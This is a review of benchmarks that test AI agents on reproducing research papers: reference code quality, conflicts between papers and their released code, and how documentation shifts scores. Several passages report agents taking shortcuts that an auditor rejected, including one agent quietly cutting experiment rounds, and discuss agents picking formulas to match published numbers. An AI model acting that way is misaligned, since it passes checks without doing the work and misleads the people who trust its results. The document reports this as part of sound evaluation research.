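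These results are striking because the reference is working code by specialists. But the reference is only a baseline, and some baselines are harder to beat than others. One task uses software-testing code from a 2008 paper, while others use code from 2026. The older code could be easier to beat because the field has advanced since then.

The reference may not be the best or most correct version. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra fixed a bias in the estimates that remains in the reference code. It generated every test clip faster, and its videos were on average closer to what the full computation would have produced. It still failed because the image quality of two clips fell outside the margins. No agent passed this task, although most were fast enough.

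A submission can also pass despite being worse than the original in some ways. BBQ is a circuit that decides which packet of data a network device should send next. Claude Opus 5.5 designed a faster circuit and passed, but its design takes up more of the chip than any other passing design and can't handle queues as large as those BBQ was built for. Neither drawback counted against it, but an engineer might well prefer the original.

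At least one agent in this benchmark improved on the method it was reproducing, although Faisal writes that agents "rebuild known contributions rather than inventing new ones". The task was based on QuarterPIR, a way to look something up in a database without revealing what is being looked up. The authors' server sends back one extra value for every group of entries. The client needs only one of these values, but requesting it specifically would reveal its previous lookup. Only two groups can have changed, and the client already has this information, so Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the whole set with two checksums, short values computed from all the others. According to Faisal, this reduces the data per lookup by 27%. Mang and colleagues found the idea only by reading the submitted code, because a pass doesn't reflect how much data the agent saves.

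### When do builders turn to community code?

The obvious reason to use community code is that no official code exists. This was normal for decades in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or videos. Hidasi and Czapp (2023) report in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* that researchers who wanted to compare their method with an older one had to reimplement the older one from its description. People still reimplement methods that have official code, because that code may be slow, have bugs, or use a programming language they don't know. They may also want every method in one framework so that they can evaluate all of them with the same code.

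Benchmark builders also have reason to use a reproduction team's code because the team has often tidied it already. AutoExperiment is probably an example. Kim and colleagues describe its code as the papers' publicly released repositories, but the links in their appendix lead to repositories with names like "iti-gen-reproducibility". In that repository, Gallo Fernández and colleagues modified the original ITI-GEN code by adding a random seed, fixing an image bug, and adding scripts for running each experiment and some new features.

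For a benchmark, this version is arguably better than the original, because it runs more reliably and the changes are on record. But it doesn't produce quite the same numbers as the paper. Gallo Fernández and colleagues measured ITI-GEN's image quality with FID, a standard score where lower is better, and got 54.86, while the original paper reported 60.38. They suggest that different random seeds may explain the gap, since the original paper doesn't describe how its images were generated. The two figures are 9% apart, so a benchmark that accepted only results within 5% of the published number would have rejected its own reference code on this score. AutoExperiment avoids the problem by comparing agents' results with those from a fresh run of the code.

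### How much do implementations of one algorithm differ?

ITI-GEN is an easy case, because the team started from the authors' files. When people rewrite a method from scratch, the differences can be much larger. Henderson and colleagues drew attention to this in reinforcement learning in the late 2010s by comparing several codebases. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, for instance to play a video game, and its results are sensitive to many small settings.

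Implementations of the same algorithm can still perform very differently. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trained five implementations of PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, on 56 games each. One was the original code, and the other four came from popular, actively maintained libraries. Three of the five played better than a human in half of their trials, while the other two did so in less than 15%. Even the three better implementations differed significantly from each other in nine games.

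Hundal and colleagues traced such gaps to details in the code. In a smaller test with an older algorithm, DQN, they compared two libraries that differ in how they schedule random moves. A program learning a game explores by making random moves, many at first and fewer as it improves. One library starts reducing them immediately, and the other starts much later. Both are reasonable readings of "reduce exploration over time", but they produce differently shaped learning curves.

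Differences like these can change a study's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated an earlier study using a different implementation of one of its algorithms, and two of the three outcomes they tested flipped. They also found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated implementations as interchangeable. A benchmark builder who makes the same assumption could set a target that a faithful implementation would miss.

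Reinforcement learning is an extreme case, but Hidasi and Czapp found similar problems in recommender systems when they compared the official GRU4Rec code with six community versions. The version in Microsoft Recommenders, a popular collection, was a different algorithm that shared little with GRU4Rec except its name and one type of network layer. The other five had the right basic structure, but each lacked some of the official version's features, and several had bugs. In some code, for example, the setting for how much of the network to switch off during training instead controlled how much to keep on.

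Hidasi maintains the official version and so isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check most of these faults by reading the code. The most complete of the six versions was one of the less popular ones, which undermines the common rule of trusting the version with the most GitHub stars. Its main fault was a typo that stopped it from running, which a user would easily notice. A version that runs with the wrong settings is more dangerous because its output looks valid.

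### What should a builder check before accepting community code?

None of this means that builders should refuse community code. Hidasi and Czapp point out that a correct new version makes a method available to people who couldn't use the original. But a builder should do some checking first:

- Find out where the code came from. A copy of the official repository with a short list of changes is the safest kind, and an endorsement from the original authors also helps. Hundal and colleagues had trouble installing the original DQN code, so they used a version from the library Dopamine, which DQN's authors had vouched for on GitHub.
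- Read the licence. A benchmark that deletes functions and hands out the rest is distributing a modified copy of someone's work, and code can be public without a licence that allows this.
- Record the commit and the package versions, as SUPER's experts did. If the community code started from official code, record which commit of the official code as well.
- Go through the method's features one at a time and see whether the code has them. Hidasi and Czapp did this for GRU4Rec with a simple table, and it exposed gaps in every version.
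- Run the code and see whether it recovers the paper's number, preferably on several datasets and with several random seeds. Hundal and colleagues' three good PPO implementations differed significantly in only nine of 56 games, so a builder who tested them on one of the other 47 would probably have concluded that they were equivalent.

If the reference implementation doesn't reproduce the paper's reported number, either the code or the number could be wrong. Running the official code will often show which. If there is no official code, the benchmark builder is probably better off choosing another paper, because an agent could fail the task without making a mistake.

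## How often does released code depart from its paper, and which should decide?

Official code at a fixed commit can run without errors and still disagree with its paper. The code may use a different learning rate from the one in the paper, or include a step the paper never mentions. Benchmark builders need to know how common this is, and they need a rule for whether the paper or the code counts as correct. Without that rule, an agent could fail for following the paper exactly.

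### What counts as a discrepancy?

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, built a dataset to test whether language models can find such conflicts. They define a *paper-code discrepancy* as a conflict between the method in a paper and the method in its code, serious enough that the code doesn't faithfully reproduce what the paper describes. They distinguish three types:

- **Difference:** the code does something other than what the paper describes. One paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. The code takes the maximum instead of the average, so confidence is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
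- **Paper omission:** the code has an important component that the paper leaves out. One paper describes a three-layer network but not the batch normalization (a rescaling of the values passing between layers) that the code applies after the first two layers.
- **Code omission:** the paper describes a step that the code lacks. One paper trains a classifier on a mixture of original and generated images of digits, but the released script can load only one of the two sets at a time.

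Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude ordinary bugs, which have nothing to do with the paper's description. They also exclude default settings that differ from the paper's if a user can select the paper's settings in a configuration file or on the command line. Finally, they exclude routine engineering details, such as adding a tiny number to a denominator for numerical stability.

The distinction between a discrepancy and a bug is unclear. In one of their cases, the paper penalizes negative values of a certain quantity, while the code penalizes positive ones. Most programmers would call that a bug, but it is sensible to include the case because the code looks reasonable on its own, and a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the code with the paper's formula.

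### The FiLM example

Another case involves FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), a way for one input to adjust how a neural network processes another. In this paper, two small networks produce a scale σ and a shift μ, and the layer uses them to change each feature *f*:

new *f* = σ × *f* + μ

The paper puts no limits on σ or μ, but the code first passes both through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

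Suppose a feature has the value 4, and the small networks produce a scale of 3 and a shift of −2. According to the paper, the new value is 3 × 4 − 2 = 10. In the code, the sigmoid turns 3 into about 0.95 and −2 into about 0.12, so the new value is about 3.9. The paper's layer can enlarge a feature, flip its sign or lower it, while the code's can only shrink it and then add a small positive amount.

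Baumgärtner and Gurevych label this a paper omission because the paper doesn't mention the sigmoid, though "difference" would fit almost as well. The rest of the network may partly compensate during training, so the effect on the final result could be large or negligible. An agent working from the paper alone would have no reason to add the sigmoid.

Conflicts between a paper and its code usually have innocent causes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych mention papers and code written by different people, text simplified for readability, and late code changes that never reached the manuscript.

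### How SciCoQA found 92 real cases

Some of the cases come from GitHub issues, where users publicly report problems with a repository. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories that link to a paper. They used a small language model to pick out 232 that seemed to report a discrepancy, then read those and kept 59.

The other cases come from 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper, mostly for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge or for special conference tracks. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible discrepancies, of which the researchers kept 65. Two models then checked all the remaining cases against the papers and code, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This left 92 discrepancies in 72 papers, with 42 from issues and 50 from reports. (The dataset also has 543 artificial cases, which GPT-5 made by editing code. They are useful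 for testing models but say nothing about how often real code departs from its paper.)

Of the 92 cases, 51 are differences between the paper and the code, 29 are paper omissions (in the code but not the paper) and 12 are code omissions (in the paper but not the code). Paper omissions make up half of the cases from reports, but only about a tenth of those from GitHub. Someone who looks up one step of a method in the code will notice if it is missing or different, but is less likely to notice an extra step somewhere else.

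These counts can't be turned into a rate for all papers. The GitHub search found one case for every 45 repositories, while the reports yielded one for every three or four. The gap is probably due more to how closely people looked than to the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined 20 of the papers more thoroughly by checking extra discrepancies that three models had reported, which brought the total for those papers to 129, or more than six each. Those 20 papers aren't typical either, since a discrepancy was what put each of them in the dataset.

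The search also missed any repository with no issues filed, and it included some unofficial ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych kept these because researchers may build on them, which makes sense for testing models. But a discrepancy in unofficial code is not evidence about the original authors' code.

To test a model, the researchers gave it a paper and its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. Another model checked whether the list included the known discrepancy. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the 92 real cases. Paper omissions were the hardest to find, because the text doesn't mention them and every repository contains many details that authors can reasonably leave out of a paper.

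That score is probably out of date. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models find errors in policy evaluation papers, which is a related task. The best models missed one error in six in February 2026, and by July one model missed only 1% of the errors in the main test. Comparing a paper with a large repository may be harder, but a builder shouldn't assume current models still miss half of all discrepancies.

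### ReproBridge: 238 contradictions

Wang and colleagues looked for discrepancies between the papers behind ReproBridge-Bench and their code. Their agents wrote down what each paper required before inspecting the code, which made them less likely to read the code's choices into the text. The agents recorded a contradiction only where an explicit statement in the paper conflicted with the code, and they found 238. They also listed 44 cases of missing code and 11 where the paper didn't specify a choice.

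The contradictions affect 669 of the benchmark's 1,029 tasks, or 65%. The most common kinds concern the training objective and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), with 41 findings each, followed by data handling with 40.

This is better evidence about recent machine learning papers than SciCoQA's counts, because Wang and colleagues started with a random sample and looked for discrepancies in every paper they kept. But it is seriously limited, because the agents only read the papers and code, and nobody systematically checked their findings by hand or measured how much each contradiction changes the results. The 65% figure also overstates the number of separate problems, since one conflicting line in a shared training script can affect every task from a paper.

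For each of the 669 tasks, the published number is compatible with what five people obtained when they followed the paper's setup. Many of the contradictions between paper and code may therefore make little difference to the result, or the five people may have corrected the code before running it.

For example, *Manifold-Aware Perturbations*, a paper about generative models, gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but the training scripts use 0.001. So do 171 experiment configuration files in the repository, which suggests that the authors used the higher rate for at least some of their published results. The learning rate controls how much a model's parameters change at each training step, and a tenfold change can ruin a training run or make almost no difference. Wang and colleagues flagged the conflict but did not test the two rates against each other.

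They also found a clear bug in the code for *Effective Model Pruning*, a paper about removing unneeded parts of neural networks. The code evaluates models on TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. It takes each picture's class from the name of its folder, but all 10,000 validation pictures are in a single folder named "images", so the code gives them all the same label without raising an error.

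With this loader, one network had a validation loss (a measure of error) of 8.898. After Wang and colleagues' agents sorted the pictures into the right folders, the loss was 2.288, close to the paper's 2.303. The paper's authors presumably had correctly sorted pictures on their own machines. SciCoQA would exclude this case as a bug, but it matters just as much to a benchmark, because the released code can't produce the published number without a repair.

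### Bioinformatics: details that authors consider unimportant

In *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 48 Python bioinformatics projects. The projects average about 19,000 lines of code and 681 functions, so checking even one by hand is a big job.

The researchers split the papers into sentences and used a similarity measure to find the function closest to each one. Three experts, from bioinformatics, software engineering and computer science, then judged whether the function did what the sentence described. The researchers counted a pair as consistent only if all three agreed, and discarded the rest.

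The researchers made the inconsistent examples by pairing sentences with the wrong functions, some from the same project and some from others. A model that does well on these examples can tell whether a function is the one a sentence describes, but it may still miss a subtle conflict like the sigmoid in FiLM, where the right function does almost what the paper describes. The researchers also chose the share of inconsistent pairs in the dataset, so that share can't be used to estimate how often bioinformatics code departs from its paper.

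Xu and colleagues' case studies are more informative about causes. The most common cause was that authors left out details they considered unimportant, which an agent may nevertheless need. The researchers stress that they weren't testing whether software is correct or looking for misconduct.

### Economics: what does a flag mean?

The largest count comes from economics, where leading journals have long required authors to publish their data and code in a replication package. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, collected 4,452 packages from five top journals. Their language-model workflow tried to repeat the calculations in each and compared the results with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

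A flag here means that the workflow found a mismatch between its results and the published ones, whereas a discrepancy in SciCoQA is about the method. Code that departs from the text can still produce every published number, as it would if the authors had used it for their tables. A typing error in a table can cause a mismatch even when the code follows the text exactly. A mismatch can also be the workflow's own mistake, and Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a check on whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly.

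The 78% figure seems alarming compared with earlier studies. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) manually checked 110 economics and political science papers and found that over 85% were fully computationally reproducible. About 25% had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing packages. In the later published version, Brodeur (2026) calls the sample highly selective and possibly an optimistic upper bound, because the journals enforce data-sharing rules. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), an automated study of 92 political science papers, had an 87% success rate but targeted at most three statistical models per paper.

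The number of results checked could explain much of the gap. If a typical article and its appendix contained 150 numbers, each with an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, about 78% of articles would have at least one mismatch. A study that checked only three numbers per article would find a mismatch in 3% of them. These inputs are invented, and real errors tend to cluster, but the example shows that a high share of articles can be flagged even when the error rate per number is low.

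Most flagged problems are also less serious than the word "discrepancy" may suggest. Cowen (2026) cites an exercise in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* in which *The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine used AI models and a human reviewer to examine 100 randomly chosen papers from the top five economics journals. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The exercise covered interpretation as well as numbers, so its ratio of grave errors to flagged issues may not apply to the problems Schwartz and colleagues flagged.

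Missing steps may matter more than wrong ones. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. They fully reproduced 58.2% when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The data cleaning and exclusions were often much harder to reconstruct than the final analysis. In SciCoQA's terms, a package that leaves out those steps has a code omission.

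### Should the code, the paper or the authors decide?

The confidence example from SciCoQA is a good test for any rule for choosing between paper and code. If a model answers a question ten times and gets three right, its confidence is 0.3 according to the paper and 1 according to the code. The code then uses these values to train another model, so the error carries over into later results.

It isn't certain which version produced the paper's results. If it was the released code, an agent that implements the paper's definition correctly will train on different data than the authors did, and could miss the published number for that reason alone.

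The TinyImageNet loader is the opposite case, since the published number agrees with the paper's description and the released code gives the wrong answer. The usual rules handle the two cases differently:

| Rule | Confidence: the code produced the published number | TinyImageNet: the released code can't produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The code decides | Rerunning the code passes, but a faithful rewrite may fail | The accepted loss is 8.898, so an agent that repairs the loader fails |
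| The paper decides | A faithful rewrite is correct, but may miss the published number | An agent that repairs the loader passes |
| The authors decide | The authors can say which definition they used | The authors can confirm that the loader needs a repair |

When the code and the paper differ, CORE-Bench accepts the code's result. This works well when the agent has the code and only needs to run it, because the agent can always get the accepted answer from the files it was given. It is unfair to an agent that has only the paper, since nothing in the text would lead it to use the maximum.

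This rule can also penalize good work, as the TinyImageNet case shows. CORE-Bench's criteria might not catch such a fault, because the code runs and can give the same output every time. A builder who uses this rule should therefore compare the code's output with the paper at least once, even if the paper isn't used in grading.

In ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues treat the paper as the authority. If the paper and code conflict, their agents record where the conflict is and which tasks it affects, and correct the code to match the paper's setup before running the experiment. This rule gives the right answer for TinyImageNet.

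In the confidence case, however, the rule can require the agent to follow the method in the text even though the published number came from something else. ReproBridge-Bench avoids most of these conflicts because its builders usually drop a task if a discrepancy substantially changes its result. Some of the mismatched results they rejected may be examples. This filter protects agents from unfair tasks, but it also removes many of the discrepancies that matter most.

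The paper can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues list typos in papers among the main reasons agents failed both with the original code and with a cleaned-up version. If the learning rate in a paper has a misplaced decimal point, an agent that follows the paper strictly will use the wrong rate.

**The authors decide.** They are the most likely to know which version they ran. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates checks of social science papers, reviews the package, runs the code step by step and talks to the original authors. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild analyses from a paper's description, uses 48 of the papers that the institute had classified as fully reproducible.

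Asking the authors is the best rule when it works, but many don't answer or can't help, as both Raff and Arvan's team found. Those who do answer may have forgotten what they ran, or may prefer the answer that makes their paper look right, so a benchmark builder should ask for evidence, such as a log or the configuration of the original run. The work is manageable because most of these benchmarks use fewer than 100 papers, and only some will have a conflict that affects a target.

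Before writing to anyone, a builder can look through the repository's history. The released code for HELIX, a method for filling gaps in time series, used a different architecture from the paper's, but Wang and colleagues' agents found another commit that matched. In such a case, the builder has picked the wrong version of the code, and there is no real conflict between the code and the paper.

If the history doesn't help, the builder can run the experiment both ways. If the two results agree within normal variation, the choice of rule hardly matters. If only the code's version gives the published number, the number should be attributed to the code, and an agent working from the paper needs to be told about the difference. In the confidence case, it would be enough to add one sentence to the task's instructions saying to use the maximum, not the average. SUPER's builders did much the same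 when they added their experts' unstated decisions to the tasks. If the builder can't establish which version produced the number, dropping the target is better than making agents guess.

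## How does documentation change what a task measures?

In the confidence example, telling the agent to use the maximum makes the task fairer but also easier, because the agent no longer has to find out how the authors defined confidence. Most documentation has both effects. As documentation becomes more complete, a task shifts from mainly testing whether an agent can work out what the authors did to mainly testing whether it can follow instructions, and the same agent's score can change greatly as a result.

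### What does a reader need to know?

To reproduce a result, a person or agent needs to know how to install the software, which command and settings to use, and how to get the paper's reported number from the program's output. Repository documentation is often incomplete on all three.

Installation gaps are the easiest to notice, because the program usually crashes. Wang and colleagues describe one in WBMM, a paper about speeding up a type of neural network layer. Working from the original release, Sonnet 4.6 couldn't install a set of vision libraries that ran on an H100, so it reproduced none of the six results that needed them. With a list of the right versions and build steps, it reproduced all six without changing the code. Alizadeh and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a social science package, whose R script failed because it never loaded dplyr, a common package for handling data.

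A mismatch in the settings is harder to notice. In the original code for HELIX, Opus 5 corrected the mismatched architecture but kept the batch size (how many examples the model processes at once) of 32. The commit that matches the paper uses a batch size of 8 and a slightly lower learning rate. On one task, Opus 5's run didn't crash, but its error was 0.153, outside the accepted range of 0.125 to 0.134. A later run with the matching settings, which also didn't crash, had an error of 0.130.

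SCIQL is a method for training programs to behave in a chosen style. The paper's table averages results over six criteria and five random seeds, but the released code produces the separate runs without averaging them. Sonnet 4.6 used one criterion, one seed and the wrong column of the output, and reported 19.70. With a script that collected the right values, the result was 55.66, fairly close to the paper's 58.6.

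### When is a gap fair?

A gap in the documentation is a fair part of the task if the agent can fill it from the materials it has or by trial and error. A missing package version usually qualifies, since the agent can try different versions until the code runs. It is also fair to make the agent search for information that is hard to find. In *REPRO-Bench*, two agents concluded that data were missing without searching the reproduction package for them, and it is reasonable to mark that wrong.

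A gap in the documentation is unfair if it leaves several valid answers and the grader accepts only one. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, one of the papers in ReproBridge-Bench, describes models that express their predictions as formulas. It measures each learned formula's tree-edit distance from the correct one, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one formula into the other. One task has four formulas and therefore four distances, but the table has room for only one number. The paper doesn't specify how to combine them, and the repository has no code that produces the table.

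Sonnet 5 added the four distances and reported 60, but the accepted answer was their mean, 15. In a second task it reported 188 instead of 47 for the same reason. It had trained the models and matched up the formulas, and its only mistake was to report the sum where the authors had used the mean.

The agent could see the published values, so it could have noticed that dividing by four gave a better match. But if an agent picks a formula because it gives the published number, it is no longer testing that number. Wang and colleagues did not let the people reproducing results resolve ambiguities this way. The fair solution is to put the word "mean" in the task, as SUPER did with similar choices.

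Gaps in papers' documentation are very common. The guides that Wang and colleagues' agents wrote for 36 papers list 932 ambiguities or missing details, about 26 per paper, though many probably have little effect on the results. In social science, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* attributes many of its agents' mismatches to papers that don't fully explain how the authors coded variables, filtered data or estimated their models.

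The problem is worse when the agent has only the paper. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, compared PaperBench's 8,921 grading requirements with the text of its 23 papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. Missing hyperparameters made up about a quarter of the gaps. A good researcher can fill some of these gaps with standard choices, but can't work out an unusual learning rate that the paper doesn't report.

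### CORE-Bench's three levels

In CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues deliberately varied how much information the agent starts with. The questions are the same at all three levels, but the agent gets the output of a finished run at one level, a Dockerfile with instructions at another, and only the README at the third.

The 2024 scores are out of date, but they show how much documentation matters. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent is a version of it that the builders adapted to the benchmark.

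| Agent and model | Outputs given | Dockerfile given | README only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The best agent's score fell by about two points when it had to run a ready-made container, and by another 36 when it had to install the software and find the command. CORE-Agent was given different hints at each level, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but AutoGPT with GPT-4o had no such hints and shows a similar drop.

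Even when given the outputs, the best agent failed 40% of the tasks. At this level, it correctly answered 88% of the questions about text but only 59% of those about figures. For one question about trust in the police, the agent opened Figures 2 and 3, but the answer was in a file named Figure_A17.pdf. This was partly a documentation problem too, because the file names didn't describe the figures, but the agent could have found the answer by opening more files.

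Extra documentation can also hinder an agent. At the medium level, GPT-4o mini sometimes ignored the Docker instructions and tried to install everything manually. In one case it was still fixing import errors more than 60 steps later, and it failed when it ran out of space in its context window.

CORE-Bench can't separate the effects of different kinds of documentation, because removing the Dockerfile takes away both the installation steps and the command. ReproBridge comes closer to doing so.

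### ReproBridge: the original release against a refined one

Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 prepare a refined version of the code for each of the 36 papers in ReproBridge-Bench. It has four parts:

- a repaired codebase, with missing pieces added
- an environment setup, which installs the right packages and fetches data
- launchers, which are scripts that run each experiment with the right settings
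- a guide, which explains the settings, the repairs, any ambiguities, and how to get from the outputs to the reported number

Before running each experiment, the agents that built these versions had to write down what it should measure. They had no access to the human reproducers' results, and they had to check that the finished version worked from a clean start.

Four models then attempted all 1,029 tasks in fresh sessions, once with the original release and once with the refined version. Each session had 24 hours per paper, and GPU experiments had eight H100s. The researchers repeated the comparison three times. An attempt succeeded only if the agent's number fell in the accepted range and a separate AI auditor found no serious fault in how the agent got it.

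| Model | Original release | Refined version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 |
| Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 |
| Mean | 76.4% | 92.6% | 16.2 |

The weakest model with the refined version did slightly better than the strongest model with the original. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 points to 3.9. Much of the difference between these models on ordinary research code therefore seems to come from how well they fill in missing details.

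However, part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect. The accepted ranges are mostly 95% prediction intervals, so up to about one faithful run in 20 should miss by chance. Opus 5's 94.7% is probably close to the highest score anyone could expect, which leaves the better models little room to widen their lead.

When Wang and colleagues gave each paper equal weight, the models still gained between 6.7 and 20.7 points, so the gains aren't due to a few papers with many tasks. However, each model did worse on three to six papers. The refined versions also needed less repair. Agents changed the code in 54 of 144 sessions with the refined versions, compared with 113 of 144 with the original releases.

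The approach worked on CORE-Bench's hard level as well. Sonnet 4.5 solved 28 of 45 tasks with the original materials and 33 with refined versions built by Sonnet 5. Its median time fell from 33 minutes to 14.

### Is the gain really due to documentation?

Only some of what the refined version adds is documentation. FlashOptim, for example, released its optimizer (the part of a training program that updates the model) but not the code for training and testing GPT-2 with it. The refined version added 6,346 lines of supporting code, which was engineering work that a README could not have replaced. With that code, Gemini's score on the 18 GPT-2 tasks rose from 0 to 18.

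Across the four models, 813 failures became successes. Wang and colleagues' agents reviewed a sample of these to estimate why. They attributed 26% of the recoveries to clearer settings and reporting rules, 12% to code repairs, 11% to compatible software, 10% to access to data and trained models, and 9% to launchers. Another 27% came from agents that had taken a shortcut with the original release but made a valid measurement with the refined one. These shares are rough because the reviewing agents assigned them by reading the records, and nobody tested each cause separately.

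The removal tests are better evidence. The researchers picked 12 papers at random, with 287 tasks in total, and gave Sonnet 5 the refined version with one part missing. When they removed the code repairs, the environment setup or the launchers, they also deleted descriptions of that part from the remaining files so that the agent couldn't easily rebuild it.

| What Sonnet 5 received | Success |
|---|---|
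| Original release | 73.9% |
| Opus 5's leftover files from an earlier attempt | 81.2% |
| Full refined version | 93.0% |
| Refined version without the code repairs | 87.8% |
| Refined version without the environment setup | 88.5% |
| Refined version without the guide | 89.2% |
| Refined version without the launchers | 89.9% |

Removing any one part lowered the score by 3.1 to 5.2 points, while the full version scored 19.1 points higher than the original release. No single part explains most of the improvement, and an agent can partly make up for a missing one. Without the environment setup for WBMM, Sonnet 5 rebuilt the software itself, including one library it had to compile from source, and got measurements for all 58 tasks.

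The ranking of the four parts is less certain because the largest and smallest losses differ by only six tasks, each condition was run once, and two papers supply 40% of the tasks. These results are not enough to conclude that launchers matter less than guides.

The leftover files contain code, scripts and logs from a real attempt but no organized explanation. They helped, but the refined version scored 11.8 points higher. The two came from separate runs, so some of the difference may reflect better repairs rather than better organization.

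### Why did 136 results get worse?

The refined version turned 136 successes into failures, far fewer than the 813 recoveries. These failures are counted per model, so one task can appear up to four times. Two papers account for nearly half of them.

One is AuxiliaryMCMC, a paper about a method for drawing random samples, which accounts for 50. In one experiment, Opus 5 planned 100 rounds at each of three settings, saw that it would run out of time, and ran only 55 at each. Some of its numbers were in the accepted range, but the auditor rejected them because the agent had changed the procedure. An attempt with the original release also cut some rounds. The other is LiME, a method for adapting large models to many tasks, which accounts for 14. In one attempt, Sonnet 5 prepared everything in about 83 minutes and then found that each variant would take between 7 and 92 hours to train and test.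 Good instructions don't help an agent finish an experiment that is too long for its time limit.

A refined version can also contain mistakes. If its builder picks the wrong setting, every later agent may inherit it, whereas agents that start from the original code might choose differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but don't report how many of the 136 it explains.

### Cost and a second comparison

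Building the 36 refined versions cost $5,026 in model fees, or about $140 per paper. Agents that used them spent less, and according to Wang and colleagues, the savings would cover those fees after 8 complete rounds of all 36 papers with Sonnet 4.6, 13 with Sonnet 5 and 9 with Opus 5. They give no figure for Gemini, but it saved only about $66 per round, so it would need roughly 76 rounds. These figures exclude GPU time. Few people will reproduce the same 36 papers that often, so the better reason to pay for refinement is the higher success rate.

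Liu and colleagues also tested a structured package on 15 PaperBench papers that had public code. Sonnet 4.6 scored 57.4% with the paper and repository and 64.4% with the package, and its gain was largest on the hardest tasks. However, they built the packages partly from PaperBench's rubrics, which list the requirements that the grader later checked, so agents given a package had some information about what they would be graded on. ReproBridge is stronger evidence because its builders never saw the reference results.

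Documentation doesn't help with every kind of programming. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested files that explain a repository to coding agents and found no significant improvement on ordinary software tasks, even though the agents followed the instructions in the files. One likely reason is that an agent fixing a bug can learn most of what it needs from the code. Sonnet 5, by contrast, could not have learned from the Concept Bottleneck code whether to add or average.

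### What happens when people do the reproducing?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware, spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, and didn't contact the papers' authors.

Of the 22 papers, seven had public code and data, and the other 15 had only data. The researchers reproduced five of the seven papers with code and partly reproduced one more, so they at least partly reproduced 86% of that group. Of the 15 with only data, they reproduced one and partly reproduced four, or 33%. These counts are generous, because the researchers didn't complete all the experiments for any of the seven papers with code.

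They also recorded that in four papers the authors hadn't explained how they split the data for training and testing, and that in five the dataset online didn't match the description. All nine problems occurred in papers that the researchers failed to reproduce. But they at least partly reproduced every paper where the code version was unclear or the random seeds were missing. Gundersen and colleagues conclude that good data documentation matters, while the quality of code documentation doesn't, as long as authors share the code.

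The second half of that conclusion is weak. Problems with shared code arise mostly in papers that shared code, and six of those seven papers succeeded, so almost any such problem would have looked harmless. The researchers classed only one paper's code in the study as poorly documented. Similarly, two thirds of the papers with only data failed, so problems common in that group would look harmful even if they weren't.

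Still, the finding about data is plausible. Even a patient reader can't work out how someone divided a dataset if there is no record of it, so leaving that information out is unfair by the standard above. Leaving code undocumented is fair, because a patient reader can work out what the code does.

Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, searched 1,008 repositories linked from ICML 2024 papers for certain standard files. About 95% had a README, so a rule that requires one, like CORE-Bench's, would exclude very few. Only 39.2% had either of the two usual files for listing dependencies. About a quarter of the repositories were set up as installable packages, which can list dependencies in another file, so at least a third had none of these files. Few had automated tests.

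These figures describe the repositories as they were in 2025, and some authors may have tidied theirs before then. The figures also show only whether a file exists. A dependency list may omit version numbers, and a README may be one line long. Wolter and Veeramacheneni couldn't tell from file names whether a repository explains its settings or how to calculate the reported number. If those explanations are missing, an agent is most likely to get a wrong answer without an error message.

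### Which level of documentation should a builder choose?

How much documentation a benchmark should give the agent depends on what the score is for. To test whether agents can cope with research code as it is released, a builder should keep the incomplete READMEs and broken dependencies, and fix only the gaps that leave several valid answers. To test whether agents can run experiments correctly, it is better to provide a full setup and guide, so that agents don't fail just because they couldn't install the code. A journal that wants to check a submission should give the agent exactly what readers will get, because a missing instruction is a fault in the paper that the journal would want to know about.

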